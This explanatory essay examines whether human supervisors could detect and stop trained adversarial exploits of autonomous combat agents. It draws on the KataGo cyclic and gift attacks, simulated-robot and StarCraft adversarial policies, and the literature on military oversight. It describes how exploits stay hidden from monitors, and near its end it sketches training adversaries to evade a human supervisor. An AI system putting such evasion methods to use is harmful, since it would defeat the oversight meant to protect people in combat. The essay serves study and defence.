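# Human oversight as a protection against exploitable blind spots in autonomous combat agents

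## What is the dispute about?

A combat agent is software that chooses actions in battle, such as manoeuvres or targets, by a learned policy. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent perceives into an action. Engineers don't write this rule themselves. In reinforcement learning, they reward a program for doing the right thing until it arrives at a policy that works, as MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* explains. Some of these programs have flown fighter aircraft, at least in simulation. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* describes a series of dogfights that an AI won 5–0 against a human pilot. Others are already used in war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko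 and colleagues, 2025) lists AI-enabled weapons in service on land, at sea and in the air, including the Russian Lancet, a drone that reportedly can select its own target before crashing into it.

An autonomous combat agent can win nearly all its engagements and still have a blind spot, a kind of situation it consistently misjudges. An enemy who finds the blind spot can exploit it repeatedly. The usual proposed safeguard is a person who watches the agent and refuses or stops its action when it goes wrong. The dispute is about whether the exploitation would be too fast or too subtle for that person to notice and stop in time. A bill before the US House would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of such weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), though the bill exempts missile defence, where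 there is the least time to think.

### Blind spots and exploits

Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard whenever a vehicle in the next lane touches the dividing line. This rarely matters on ordinary roads, and the car's safety record is excellent. But a neighbour notices, and starts brushing the line with his wheels every morning to get in front of the car. The car's reaction is a blind spot, and the neighbour has found an exploit, which is a repeatable way for an opponent to steer an agent into a blind spot and profit from it. The trick keeps working because the car's policy stays the same.

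A computer could take the neighbour's place, driving thousands of practice runs against a copy of the car's software and keeping whatever works. The result is an adversarial policy, a strategy that an attacker trains to beat one particular agent by exploiting its blind spots rather than by playing well in general. The targeted agent is called the victim.

AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), an early account of the idea, also uses driving as its example. Older research on fooling such agents assumed an attacker who could alter the victim's sensor readings directly. Other drivers can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear; they can change what the car sees only by how they drive. An adversarial policy is similarly limited to actions open to anyone in the same environment, so a supervisor who looks for signs of tampering will find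 none.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained policies of this kind against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They assumed that the attacker can run the victim's network on any input but cannot read its weights, and that the victim's policy stays fixed while the attacker works. In war, the first assumption would mean that the attacker has a captured or stolen copy of the agent, or an imitation close enough to practise on, though the researchers do not make this comparison themselves. Their adversaries beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. The researchers wanted this result because it shows that the adversaries won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by being stronger players. They also found that the core weakness remained when KataGo's training included games against the attack. If developers could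 reliably train such weaknesses away, there would be less reason to ask a human supervisor to catch them.

### Average and worst case

An agent's average performance is how well it does against the general run of opponents and situations. Its worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent who suits it least. A high average is compatible with a terrible worst case, and a little arithmetic shows how. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an agent wins 98% of ordinary engagements but only 5% of those that fall in its blind spot, and let *q* be the share of engagements that fall there. Then

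overall win rate = 0.98 × (1 − *q*) + 0.05 × *q*.

If the blind spot comes up once in a thousand tests, the agent wins 97.9% of the time, and no tester would notice a problem. The same agent's win rate falls to 51.5% if an enemy learns to trigger the blind spot in half of all engagements. The test measured performance at only one value of *q*, which is how often the blind spot comes up, and an enemy can change that value.

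Game theory has an exact measure of an agent's vulnerability, called exploitability, which Wang and colleagues use. It is how much more the best possible opponent gains against the agent than it would if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute this number for Go, let alone for a battle. A successful adversarial policy gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a failed search for one is very little evidence that exploitability is low.

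Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described the military version of this problem years before the Go attacks. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) wrote that everyone who works at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, but a weapon operates against people who want it to fail. He listed "behavioral hacking", the exploitation of predictable behaviour, among the ways they might make it fail. This differs from ordinary brittleness, where a system fails without an opponent searching for its weak points. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned its job in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Much of the evidence about human supervisors comes from ordinary brittleness, so using it to predict how they would fare against an opponent requires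 care.

### In, on and out of the loop

Scharre sorts human control by what the machine does while the person decides. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can watch and step in before the harm is done. An override is a supervisor's act of stopping, changing or taking over what the agent is doing.

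The first two arrangements are both in military use. C-RAM, a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, tracks its targets automatically and marks off a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft, but a person verifies each target and presses a button before the system fires. Scharre counted at least 30 countries that, as of 2016, had similar defences that can switch to an on-the-loop mode. They have this mode because a salvo may arrive faster than anyone can approve the shots.

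The arrangement matters to him because of what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. An in-the-loop system has in principle done nothing yet when the supervisor looks at it, whereas an on-the-loop system keeps acting while the supervisor works out that something is wrong.

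However, the labels describe how a system is built, which may not show who decides. Simpson imagines a future ship defence that must engage 1,000 targets within five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is formally in the loop, but Simpson doubts that the operator could be responsible for any particular shot, since there is no time to judge one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a single weapon may move between human-authorised and machine-executed modes during a mission, so one label may not fit it throughout.

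### The case for the human as fail-safe

Scharre's argument for keeping a person in the loop begins with the risk of accidents. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, he holds that a complex system whose parts quickly affect one another will eventually fail in a way that no tester foresaw. War makes this worse because the enemy has good reason to look for failures. Because an army fields many weapons of the same type, the same fault can appear in all of them at once. In the extreme case, they keep attacking the wrong targets, including their own side, until they run out of ammunition.

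A person who must approve each engagement interrupts that process. Scharre compares the operator to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, because the pause lets someone look at what happened before the next engagement. People can also draw on knowledge the system lacks. In 1983 a Soviet warning computer reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. He correctly reported a malfunction. Scharre recommends combining humans and machines, with the machine supplying speed and precision and the human supplying judgement, as in the mixed human-computer teams that played the best chess when he was writing.

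This argument is good on limiting damage but weaker on detecting an exploit, as Scharre's own main example shows. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and by his account people were in the loop both times. They prevented neither loss, but they regained control quickly once it was clear that the system was misbehaving, so two accidents did not become many. A downed friendly aircraft makes a fault obvious. When an opponent uses an exploit to win engagements that the agent should have won, the result is a run of defeats, which could have many causes.

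Scharre also concedes that human oversight has limits. In a footnote he grants that a human partner adds nothing in chess games with 30 to 60 seconds to a move, and may do harm by introducing errors. He expects the time a human needs to be useful to lengthen as computers improve, until no amount is enough, and he draws a parallel with missile defence. He also warns that operators who trust the machine without question are in the loop "in name only". In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he expected strong competitive pressure to remove people from at least some decisions. He argued for keeping them because nobody knows beforehand what the enemy will do, even if a system does well in testing.

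Scharre wrote about failures of every kind, while Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, brought deliberate attacks on machine learning into the debate over "meaningful human control", the principle that people must keep real and not merely formal control over weapons. Their title refers to an experiment in which slight changes to a picture of a school bus led an image classifier to label it an ostrich. They argue that no human operator would make that mistake, so a person with proper control over the weapon could prevent it from striking the bus. They see no way to fix such weaknesses with today's deep learning methods, and conclude that the possibility of deliberate attacks calls for a high standard of human control.

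The school bus example is close to the ideal case for oversight, because the attack fools the machine's perception but not the human's, and the supervisor can spot the error by looking. Against an adversarial policy, the agent may perceive everything accurately and still respond wrongly. To catch that error, the supervisor has to judge the agent's decision, and the agent may be better at such decisions than the supervisor is.

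Amoroso and colleagues also identify a problem with their own remedy. An operator who cannot inspect the scene directly depends on the machine's reports and explanations, and an attacker can corrupt both. They cite a study in which researchers altered a picture of a truck so that a classifier still labelled it correctly but gave an explanation based entirely on the cloudy sky behind it. In a similar attack on a weapon, an operator who checked its explanation before approving a strike would be checking one that the enemy had manipulated.

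### The case against relying on a supervisor

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, published *Hands on the Trigger* by Jacqueline Viteznik. She mainly argues that on-the-loop supervision "collapses into rubber-stamping" under realistic conditions, for several reasons that reinforce one another. Operators show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss problems it does not flag, and time pressure makes this bias stronger. The machine also works too fast for a person to take in a recommendation, put it in context and countermand it in time. She writes that such an operator is only "witnessing an automated decision".

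Viteznik supports human oversight. She wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defences. She also wants Congress to make developers document a system's known failure modes before they can win a contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation presents her report as finding that meaningful human control is both necessary and achievable. She cites Scharre throughout, and they agree that a person should approve lethal engagements whenever there is time. They disagree about what to do when there isn't. Scharre thinks a human on the loop is still possible and desirable in fast engagements, provided communications hold. Viteznik thinks that arrangement works poorly in practice, even though it performs well on paper.

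Her report makes two claims about exploits that support different conclusions. In the summary, she warns that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to spot the failures of a machine-learning system consistently in real time. Later, she argues for keeping humans involved because they can recognise adversarial attacks that algorithms cannot. She takes this point from an essay by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research body, which she also cites for the well-known demonstration in which tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit. Both claims can be true of different attacks. A person can immediately recognise a stop sign with tape on it, but that doesn't mean a person would recognise a feint that a computer has tuned against one particular agent.

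Neither report alone answers the question. Scharre shows that people can contain a failure they have noticed, but Viteznik shows that people under pressure often don't notice failures. The full sceptical position is that a supervisor would be little protection against a trained exploit. It combines Viteznik's premises about supervisors with a premise about exploits from research on games.

### Four conditions

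For a supervisor to protect an agent against a given exploit, four things have to be true:

1. The exploit is visible to a person.
2. It is visible early enough.
3. The supervisor is attentive, and has the authority and the means to act.
4. The override does better than leaving the agent alone.

The case for oversight fails for a given exploit if any one of the four conditions fails. Even if each condition holds 80% of the time, given that the ones before it hold, all four hold together only about 41% of the time.

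An exploit is visible if the supervisor at the console can notice it during the engagement with the displays available, rather than only in a later replay by an analyst who knows how it ended. Visibility depends on both the exploit and the equipment, since a supervisor may see the battle only through the agent's own sensors.

The second condition is about the intervention window, the time between when a person could first see signs of an exploit and the last moment when an override would still help. When the harm lies in a single action, requiring approval keeps this window open for as long as needed, because the system waits. But an opponent can also lead an agent through a series of moves that each look reasonable when they come up for approval, so that the position is already lost by the time one of them looks wrong.

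Human oversight depends on the operator's attention, authority and means to intervene, and each can fail separately. Automation bias weakens attention. An operator who notices a problem may lack the authority to halt the mission, or may lose the radio link. Scharre notes that crews who sit next to an on-the-loop weapon can physically disable it, while a remote supervisor has to go through software and a connection that the enemy will try to jam.

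The fourth condition is the easiest to forget. An override replaces the agent's choice with another, which may be worse. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers, who are told to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle of climb, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Such a correction is a wrongful override, meaning one that interferes with an agent that was acting well and was not being exploited.

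Simpson gives an example of experts misjudging an AI's move. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, move 37, that commentators found unthinkable. Fan Hui, a professional who was judging the match, recalled his first reaction as "it's just bad", but the move won the game. Simpson thinks human observers would probably have rejected it even if an AI had recommended it to them, and he expects military decision aids to produce similar surprises. The supervisor of a combat agent could struggle to tell a brilliant move from an exploited blunder, because at the time both can look like strange behaviour from a system that is usually right. A supervisor trained to distrust strange behaviour will stop more exploits but also more winning moves. Whether he helps on balance depends on whether he meets exploits or winning moves more often, and on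 whether he and the agent achieve synergy, meaning that they do better together than the better of the two would alone.

### An argument from separate literatures

Very few people have published anything on what the Go attacks imply for weapons. Wang and colleagues, who developed the attacks, come closest, but only in passing. Their slides for a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, list autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and automated traders as settings where being superhuman most of the time is not good enough. Their written warning, quoted in cApStAn's *Human player defeats AI at the board game Go*, mentions financial trading and vehicles but not weapons. In *David beats Go-liath*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applied the lesson to driverless cars and chatbots. Simpson does apply lessons from Go to military command, but bases the argument on AlphaGo's brilliance rather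 than KataGo's blind spots.

The writers on weapons had mostly not seen the Go results. Scharre's report (2016) and the article by Amoroso and colleagues (May 2022) came out before the first version of the Go paper, which appeared in November 2022. Viteznik wrote well after it but does not cite it. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) had warned militaries that reinforcement-learning systems were particularly unpredictable and hard to control, but the warning was general and did not cover what a supervisor could do.

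The argument about oversight and exploits combines research done for different purposes. Computer scientists showed that a very strong agent can have blind spots that an attacker can find by training. Psychologists and accident investigators studied people who supervise machines, mostly in settings where no enemy was trying to deceive the person or the machine. Applying these findings to combat assumes that a battlefield resembles a Go board in the respects that matter, and in some it clearly does not. Go has fixed rules, a board that both players see completely, and an opponent who will play as many practice games as the attacker has the resources to run. An enemy in the field may encounter an agent only a few times and have a poor view each time, which makes an exploit harder to find. An exploit is also harder for the supervisor to catch, because the supervisor's view is no better.

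## Would a human have seen the attacks that beat Go programs?

Wang and colleagues published many of their games against KataGo, including one with commentary by a strong player. Readers can therefore follow an exploit of a superhuman agent from start to finish and ask what a person watching could have noticed. This evidence comes from a board game and applies to weapons only by analogy.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and stones never move. The empty points directly next to a connected group of stones are the group's liberties, and a player captures an enemy group by filling all of them. A group that can no longer avoid capture is dead, but players usually leave dead stones on the board because capturing them takes extra moves. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

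### How the adversary learned to beat KataGo

KataGo picks its moves with a neural network and a search. For a given position, the network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Each step is called a visit, so more visits mean a more thorough search. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

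Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves. The researchers instead trained a new network, the adversary, by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained it only on its own turns because they wanted it to beat KataGo, not imitate it. A program that plays itself can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies during search, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random settings and would have lost almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so it first played an early, weak version, then stronger ones, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search per move.

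The first adversary this training produced beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass while KataGo seemed far ahead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and it had more points under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass. They then repeated the training against the patched program and got a second adversary that used a completely different method, the cyclic attack. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

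The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Both games are on the project's website under *Human games*. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public during a month on an online server and ended with a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

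### A ring of stones

The attack begins with a small group of the adversary's stones in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group, linking its own stones into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. For much of the game KataGo could easily save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside it or by connecting it to other KataGo stones. KataGo often does neither, because its network rates the ring as safe, and the adversary captures the ring.

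David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the error occurs because the network counts a group's liberties by passing information along the stones. In a ring, the information travels all the way round, and the network can't detect that the information has returned to its starting point. It therefore counts the same liberties several times, so a ring that is nearly out of liberties appears to have plenty.

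Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape matters. They took positions containing a ring and broke the ring by changing one or two stones, choosing changes that barely affected the score or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. So the fault lies in how the network evaluates a position rather than in the information it receives.

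Large rings are very rare in ordinary play, so the flaw hardly mattered until an opponent learned to bring them about in game after game.

People can learn to do this too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a top professional would beat practically anyone. This is fairly good news for oversight, because a person who understands a trick well enough to play it should also be able to recognise it when an opponent tries it.

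### The published game

Pelrine's commentary, *Game analysis*, is on the project's website. In the game he chose, KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move against a slightly earlier version of the cyclic adversary.

The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% by move 9. Pelrine agrees that a strong human in KataGo's position would have had a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Otherwise the adversary played mostly near the edges and let KataGo take over the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helped the adversary later, because a player who is very strong in an area can safely leave an opponent's moves there unanswered. Anyone supervising KataGo at this point would have correctly concluded that an excellent player was crushing a bad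 one.

At move 74 the adversary began using its dead stones to set up an encirclement. Over the next hundred or so moves it slowly surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, which KataGo was joining into a ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine marks a point where one stone would have been enough. He thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move, and he describes the whole plan as "a trap that would be easy for a human to see and avoid". The game went on for another 109 moves after move 189, and KataGo lost by 83.5 points.

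The intervention window lasted 115 moves, counting from the start of the encirclement at move 74, and about half of those moves were KataGo's own. This count is generous, because nobody could have been sure at move 74 what the adversary's stones were for, and the signs built up only gradually. But the rescue stayed easy until the end, so a supervisor who first looked at the top left just before move 189 could still have won the game for KataGo.

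A supervisor who approved KataGo's moves one by one might still have missed its mistake at move 189. The ring needed a stone, but KataGo played elsewhere. If the supervisor had checked only whether the proposed move was reasonable, he might well have approved it. To catch the mistake, he would have had to check whether somewhere else on the board was more urgent, which requires forming his own view of the position.

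A false alarm would have done little harm in this game. KataGo was so far ahead that it could waste a move and still win, so a supervisor could have insisted on protecting the ring without being sure it was in danger. In a close game, an unnecessary defensive move would do more harm.

### Three ways of supervising KataGo

Pelrine's judgement applies to a supervisor who reads the board. People who oversee complicated machines often watch a summary of what the machine is doing. The obvious summary here is KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, and a supervisor who relied on it would have done badly.

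Wang and colleagues found that in the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. They also found that KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 games with a modest search, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 games at 10 million visits. So by the time the estimate fell, the ring had usually been impossible to save for several moves.

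The same failure occurred with the first adversary, which tricked KataGo into passing. The researchers examined 250 games in which KataGo played this adversary without using search. After its final move in each game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only three.

The estimate sometimes moves earlier, but not in a way that a supervisor could easily use. In a second game from *Game analysis*, KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at 91% at move 248. At move 250 the figure was below 1%. By move 254 it was back above 99%, which would have given a supervisor alarmed by the drop a reason to relax. It then fell below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and dropped again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring at move 273.

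An alarm could be triggered by swings in KataGo's estimate, whatever the latest number was. The swings started more than twenty moves before the capture, which is much more warning than one move, but it is unclear whether KataGo could still have saved its stones by then. The swings also came during a ko fight, in which the players keep recapturing the same point, and such fights can make a program's estimate jump in ordinary games too. The alarm would need testing on normal games to show how often it goes off falsely.

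The estimate is reliable in nearly all positions, but because it comes from the network with the blind spot, it fails in exactly the ones the supervisor is there to catch.

A supervisor who doesn't trust KataGo's first answer can tell it to search for longer, and this works against some traps. Wang and colleagues took ten lost games and went back to KataGo's last chance to win in each. KataGo had chosen a losing move every time with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight of the ten games with 500,000. But these games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with a shallow search.

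The finished adversary had trained against deeper searches, and its traps were harder to find. The researchers picked five positions from games it had won against KataGo at a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits in each. KataGo chose a losing move all five times. If 10 million visits take an hour, a billion take about four days, so the search would not finish in time to help a supervisor during a timed game. The supervisor would also need a reason to request the extra search when KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 99%.

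Search is more useful when a person directs it to the right moves. The release notes collected with KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental option from October 2025 for people who analyse games with the program. The user plays out a line of moves until KataGo finds a good move it had overlooked. When the user steps back to an earlier position, the program is far more likely to find the tactic from there. A supervisor who suspected that a ring was in danger could use this option to play out its capture, and KataGo could then work out the best defence. He would still have to form that suspicion himself by looking at the board.

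### Later attacks and the programs of 2026

The findings above concern a program from 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had adopted in December 2022, was to start a small share of the program's training games from positions with rings. The second was a nine-round arms race in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the old kind.

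Each defence made attacks harder, and KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but no defence withstood an adversary trained specifically against the defended program.

| Program under attack | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions in training | 65% | 27% |
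| KataGo, May 2024, with more of the same training | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 59% | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | – | 78% |

The higher figures for May 2024 show that another five months of defensive training had not solved the problem. They don't show that KataGo had become weaker, because the rows involve different adversaries. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version used about 9% as much computing power in training as that version had.

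One of the new adversaries used a different method, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently as part of an exchange. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. A group that had been dead comes back to life, ruining KataGo's position. This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it did worse than the cyclic adversaries against deeper searches.

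The new attacks were no harder for a human supervisor to handle than the old one. The cyclic variants differ in the size and place of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues call these differences subtle to a human and say that they barely affect how difficult the defence is. They judge that an amateur could defend against the attacks virtually every time. Against the cyclic attacks in their main examples, the amateur captures the inside group before the adversary captures the ring, and against the gift attack, the amateur doesn't offer the gift. These defences are easy to explain to a beginner. KataGo, by contrast, trained on a great many examples and still didn't learn a rule that covered the next variant. This is the best evidence from Go for human supervision, since one short lesson would have prepared the supervisor for a whole family of attacks, including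 ones that didn't exist yet.

There seems to be no published attack on a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024, so it is uncertain whether the programs of late 2026 have the same weakness. KataGo's release notes up to May 2026 mention no fix, but they are weak evidence because the networks are released separately from the software that runs them. In summer 2026, KataGo's developers released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, reports that these networks play much more strongly and misread complicated fights less often. The switch to transformers alone probably did not remove the blind spot, since the transformer program of Tseng and colleagues was also vulnerable. However, that program had far less training than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one might do better. An attacker could probably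 still train an adversary that beats the newest KataGo, but would probably need more computing power than in 2022.

Strong players can also beat KataGo with conventional play, but only with a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a three-game match against the program. He won the second by 4.5 points with a two-stone head start, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to the Korean reporter 천 (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

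Shin, the best player in the world, seems to have won by ordinary good play rather than a cyclic attack. He needed two extra stones to win narrowly, while Pelrine, who is not a professional, could give a version of KataGo nine stones and still win. The programs were not identical, but the difference gives an idea of how much an exploit helps. It also shows why a supervisor of KataGo would have to be selective about overruling it. In most positions even Shin would make the program's play worse by doing so, though in a few a beginner would improve it.

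### Knowing when to step in

Tseng and colleagues came close to defining what a supervisor can contribute. They call a program human-robust if an "omniscient observer" could never get a consistently and substantially better result by handing some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The person must make the better choice on purpose and without hindsight. No program they tested met this standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could have stopped the attacks.

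This definition depends on an omniscient observer who knows when the program is about to fail. A real supervisor doesn't know this. Tseng and colleagues included the observer because the person would otherwise have to foresee the program's failures, which they think is often unrealistic, or play better than the program all the time. Their result therefore shows that a human override would have worked if the human had known when to make it, but not that the human would have known.

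They also exclude lucky rescues from their definition of robustness. Beginners sometimes hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can happen to spoil an adversary's plan. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in an early version of KataGo. As their adversary improved against later versions, it began to lose more often to this weaker one, which they think was more inclined to make safe moves when far ahead. Ignoring such luck makes sense when defining robustness, but a supervisor has no reason to ignore it. He could routinely protect every large group once the program is well ahead, and save some games without recognising an attack.

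Hindsight also limits what Pelrine's commentary can show about supervisors. He knew that KataGo had lost the game and how. Before the training run, he and his colleagues did not know that Go programs had trouble with rings, and by their account nobody knew that an opponent could consistently exploit it. A trap in a game is much easier to see when someone has already said that there is one, and easier still when its shape is familiar.

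Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them ever exploited the flaw. These users had few chances to notice it, since nobody was producing rings on purpose, so their record gives the sceptics only weak evidence that a person would miss an attack in progress. It does suggest that a supervisor can't count on learning an agent's blind spots by watching it succeed for years, and that the first attack will probably come as a surprise.

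A person watching a Go game also has time to notice an attack. Shin's second game against KataGo took about 4 hours 50 minutes for 290 moves, or roughly a minute per move. At that pace, the 115-move window in the published game would last nearly two hours. If two programs played each other at a move per second, it would last less than two minutes, and the supervisor would have to find the ring in a position that changed every second. Far fewer people would see the trap in time, even though it would be just as simple.

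Researchers could settle much of this by asking amateur players to supervise KataGo in a mixture of normal games and games against the adversary, without telling them which were which, and counting both the attacks they stopped and the good moves they overruled. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues report such a trial. In the human games they do report, people played against the adversary themselves, used its method against programs, or played ordinary games against the vision-transformer program to measure its strength. A novice who beats the adversary knows what each stone is for because he built his own position from an empty board, whereas a supervisor has to understand a position that a much stronger player created.

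Even a good result in such a trial would not rule out attacks designed to evade a supervisor. The adversaries trained against KataGo alone, so nothing in their training discouraged them from using traps that a person would see. Against victims that searched more deeply, they learned to set traps that took longer to close. An adversary that trained against KataGo and a supervisor together might likewise learn to prefer traps that people overlook. This training would take too many games for a human to supervise, but an attacker could use a network that imitates human players as a crude model of the supervisor. KataGo releases have supported such a network since July 2024.

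## What would an exploit of a combat agent look like to its supervisor?

A person supervising KataGo sees the same board as the program, and every stone on it is real. A combat agent's supervisor usually watches a screen, which may show only what the agent's sensors pick up. An enemy can mislead the agent alone or both the agent and the supervisor. What the supervisor could notice, and how soon, depends on the enemy's method.

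| What the enemy does | What the supervisor could notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves in a way that draws the agent into a mistake | Strange behaviour by the enemy or a bystander | Often at once, but its purpose is unclear until the agent responds badly |
| Alters the agent's inputs in a way that doesn't mislead people | Actions or labels that don't fit the scene | When the agent acts, or earlier if it must ask for approval |
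| Feeds false information to the agent and the supervisor alike | A conflict with an independent source | When someone checks that source, if there is one |
| Makes the agent lose somewhat more often | An unusual number of losses | After many engagements |

### Strange behaviour

An early experiment with simulated robots shows how odd a successful opponent can look. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used robots that other researchers had trained for contests such as penalty shootouts and sumo wrestling. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against a copy of the runner that no longer learned, and gave it less than 3% as much practice as the runner. The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground and won 86% of the games, while a normal blocker won 47%.

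When the adversarial blocker's position was then hidden from the runner, the runner won 99% of their games. So the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner perceived, not by getting in its way. But hiding a normal blocker's position hurt the runner, raising that blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%.

A spectator would notice the collapsed blocker immediately, but would probably conclude that it had broken down and that the runner was about to win. That would usually be right, since blockers that did nothing or moved at random won less than 1% of their games. A supervisor who intervened whenever an enemy looked strange would therefore raise many false alarms. A runner that goes wrong with nobody in its way is better evidence of an exploit, but this appears only once the exploit is working. A supervisor who had seen the exploit once would have a much better chance of recognizing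 it the second time.

Some lures look more sensible. In the sumo contest, a robot that falls over loses at once, so the adversary could not lie down. It knelt in the middle of the ring instead, and one of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. A spectator could mistake this for a good defensive stance. The attack was also less reliable, since the adversary won only 62% and 45% of its games against the other two victims, fewer than ordinary opponents did. Attackers in war face a similar restriction. A soldier who lies down in front of an armed robot may confuse it, but he may also get shot, so the enemy will prefer lures that are less dangerous to try.

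In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated pedestrian learned to make a robot freeze by loitering near a corner. A robot that waits for a pedestrian looks careful, so the supervisor's only clue might be that it waits too long.

An exploit can come from someone outside the enemy's visible forces. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on agents that played small battles in the strategy computer game StarCraft II. The adversary controlled neutral units that took no part in the fighting and could see only part of the battlefield. The victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8% in a battle between two groups of eight soldiers, and from 96% to zero in a battle between mixed forces of ten units each. The method also worked in a driving simulator, where the victims' success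 rate on a highway fell from 100% to 12%.

How the neutral units moved evidently mattered a great deal, and the mere presence of unfamiliar units probably doesn't explain these results. In the eight-soldier battle, neutral units trained with a more traditional objective lowered the victims' win rate by only about 20 percentage points, compared with 80 for those trained with the new method.

This exploit would be hard for a supervisor to deal with, because civilians, aid convoys and other countries' ships often have good reasons to be near a battle, and he can't treat them as enemies because an agent performs badly around them. If he noticed that their presence was affecting the agent, he could still take over or move it elsewhere. Peng and colleagues warn attackers that using too many neutral units increases the risk of detection, but they did not study whether people would notice any of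 them.

Later adversaries may also be less conspicuous than a robot lying on the floor. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained adversaries to cause large changes in a victim's actions through small changes in what the victim observed. A supervisor might still notice the adversary's behaviour, because a change that is small in the agent's data can look large to a person.

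### Inputs that only the machine misreads

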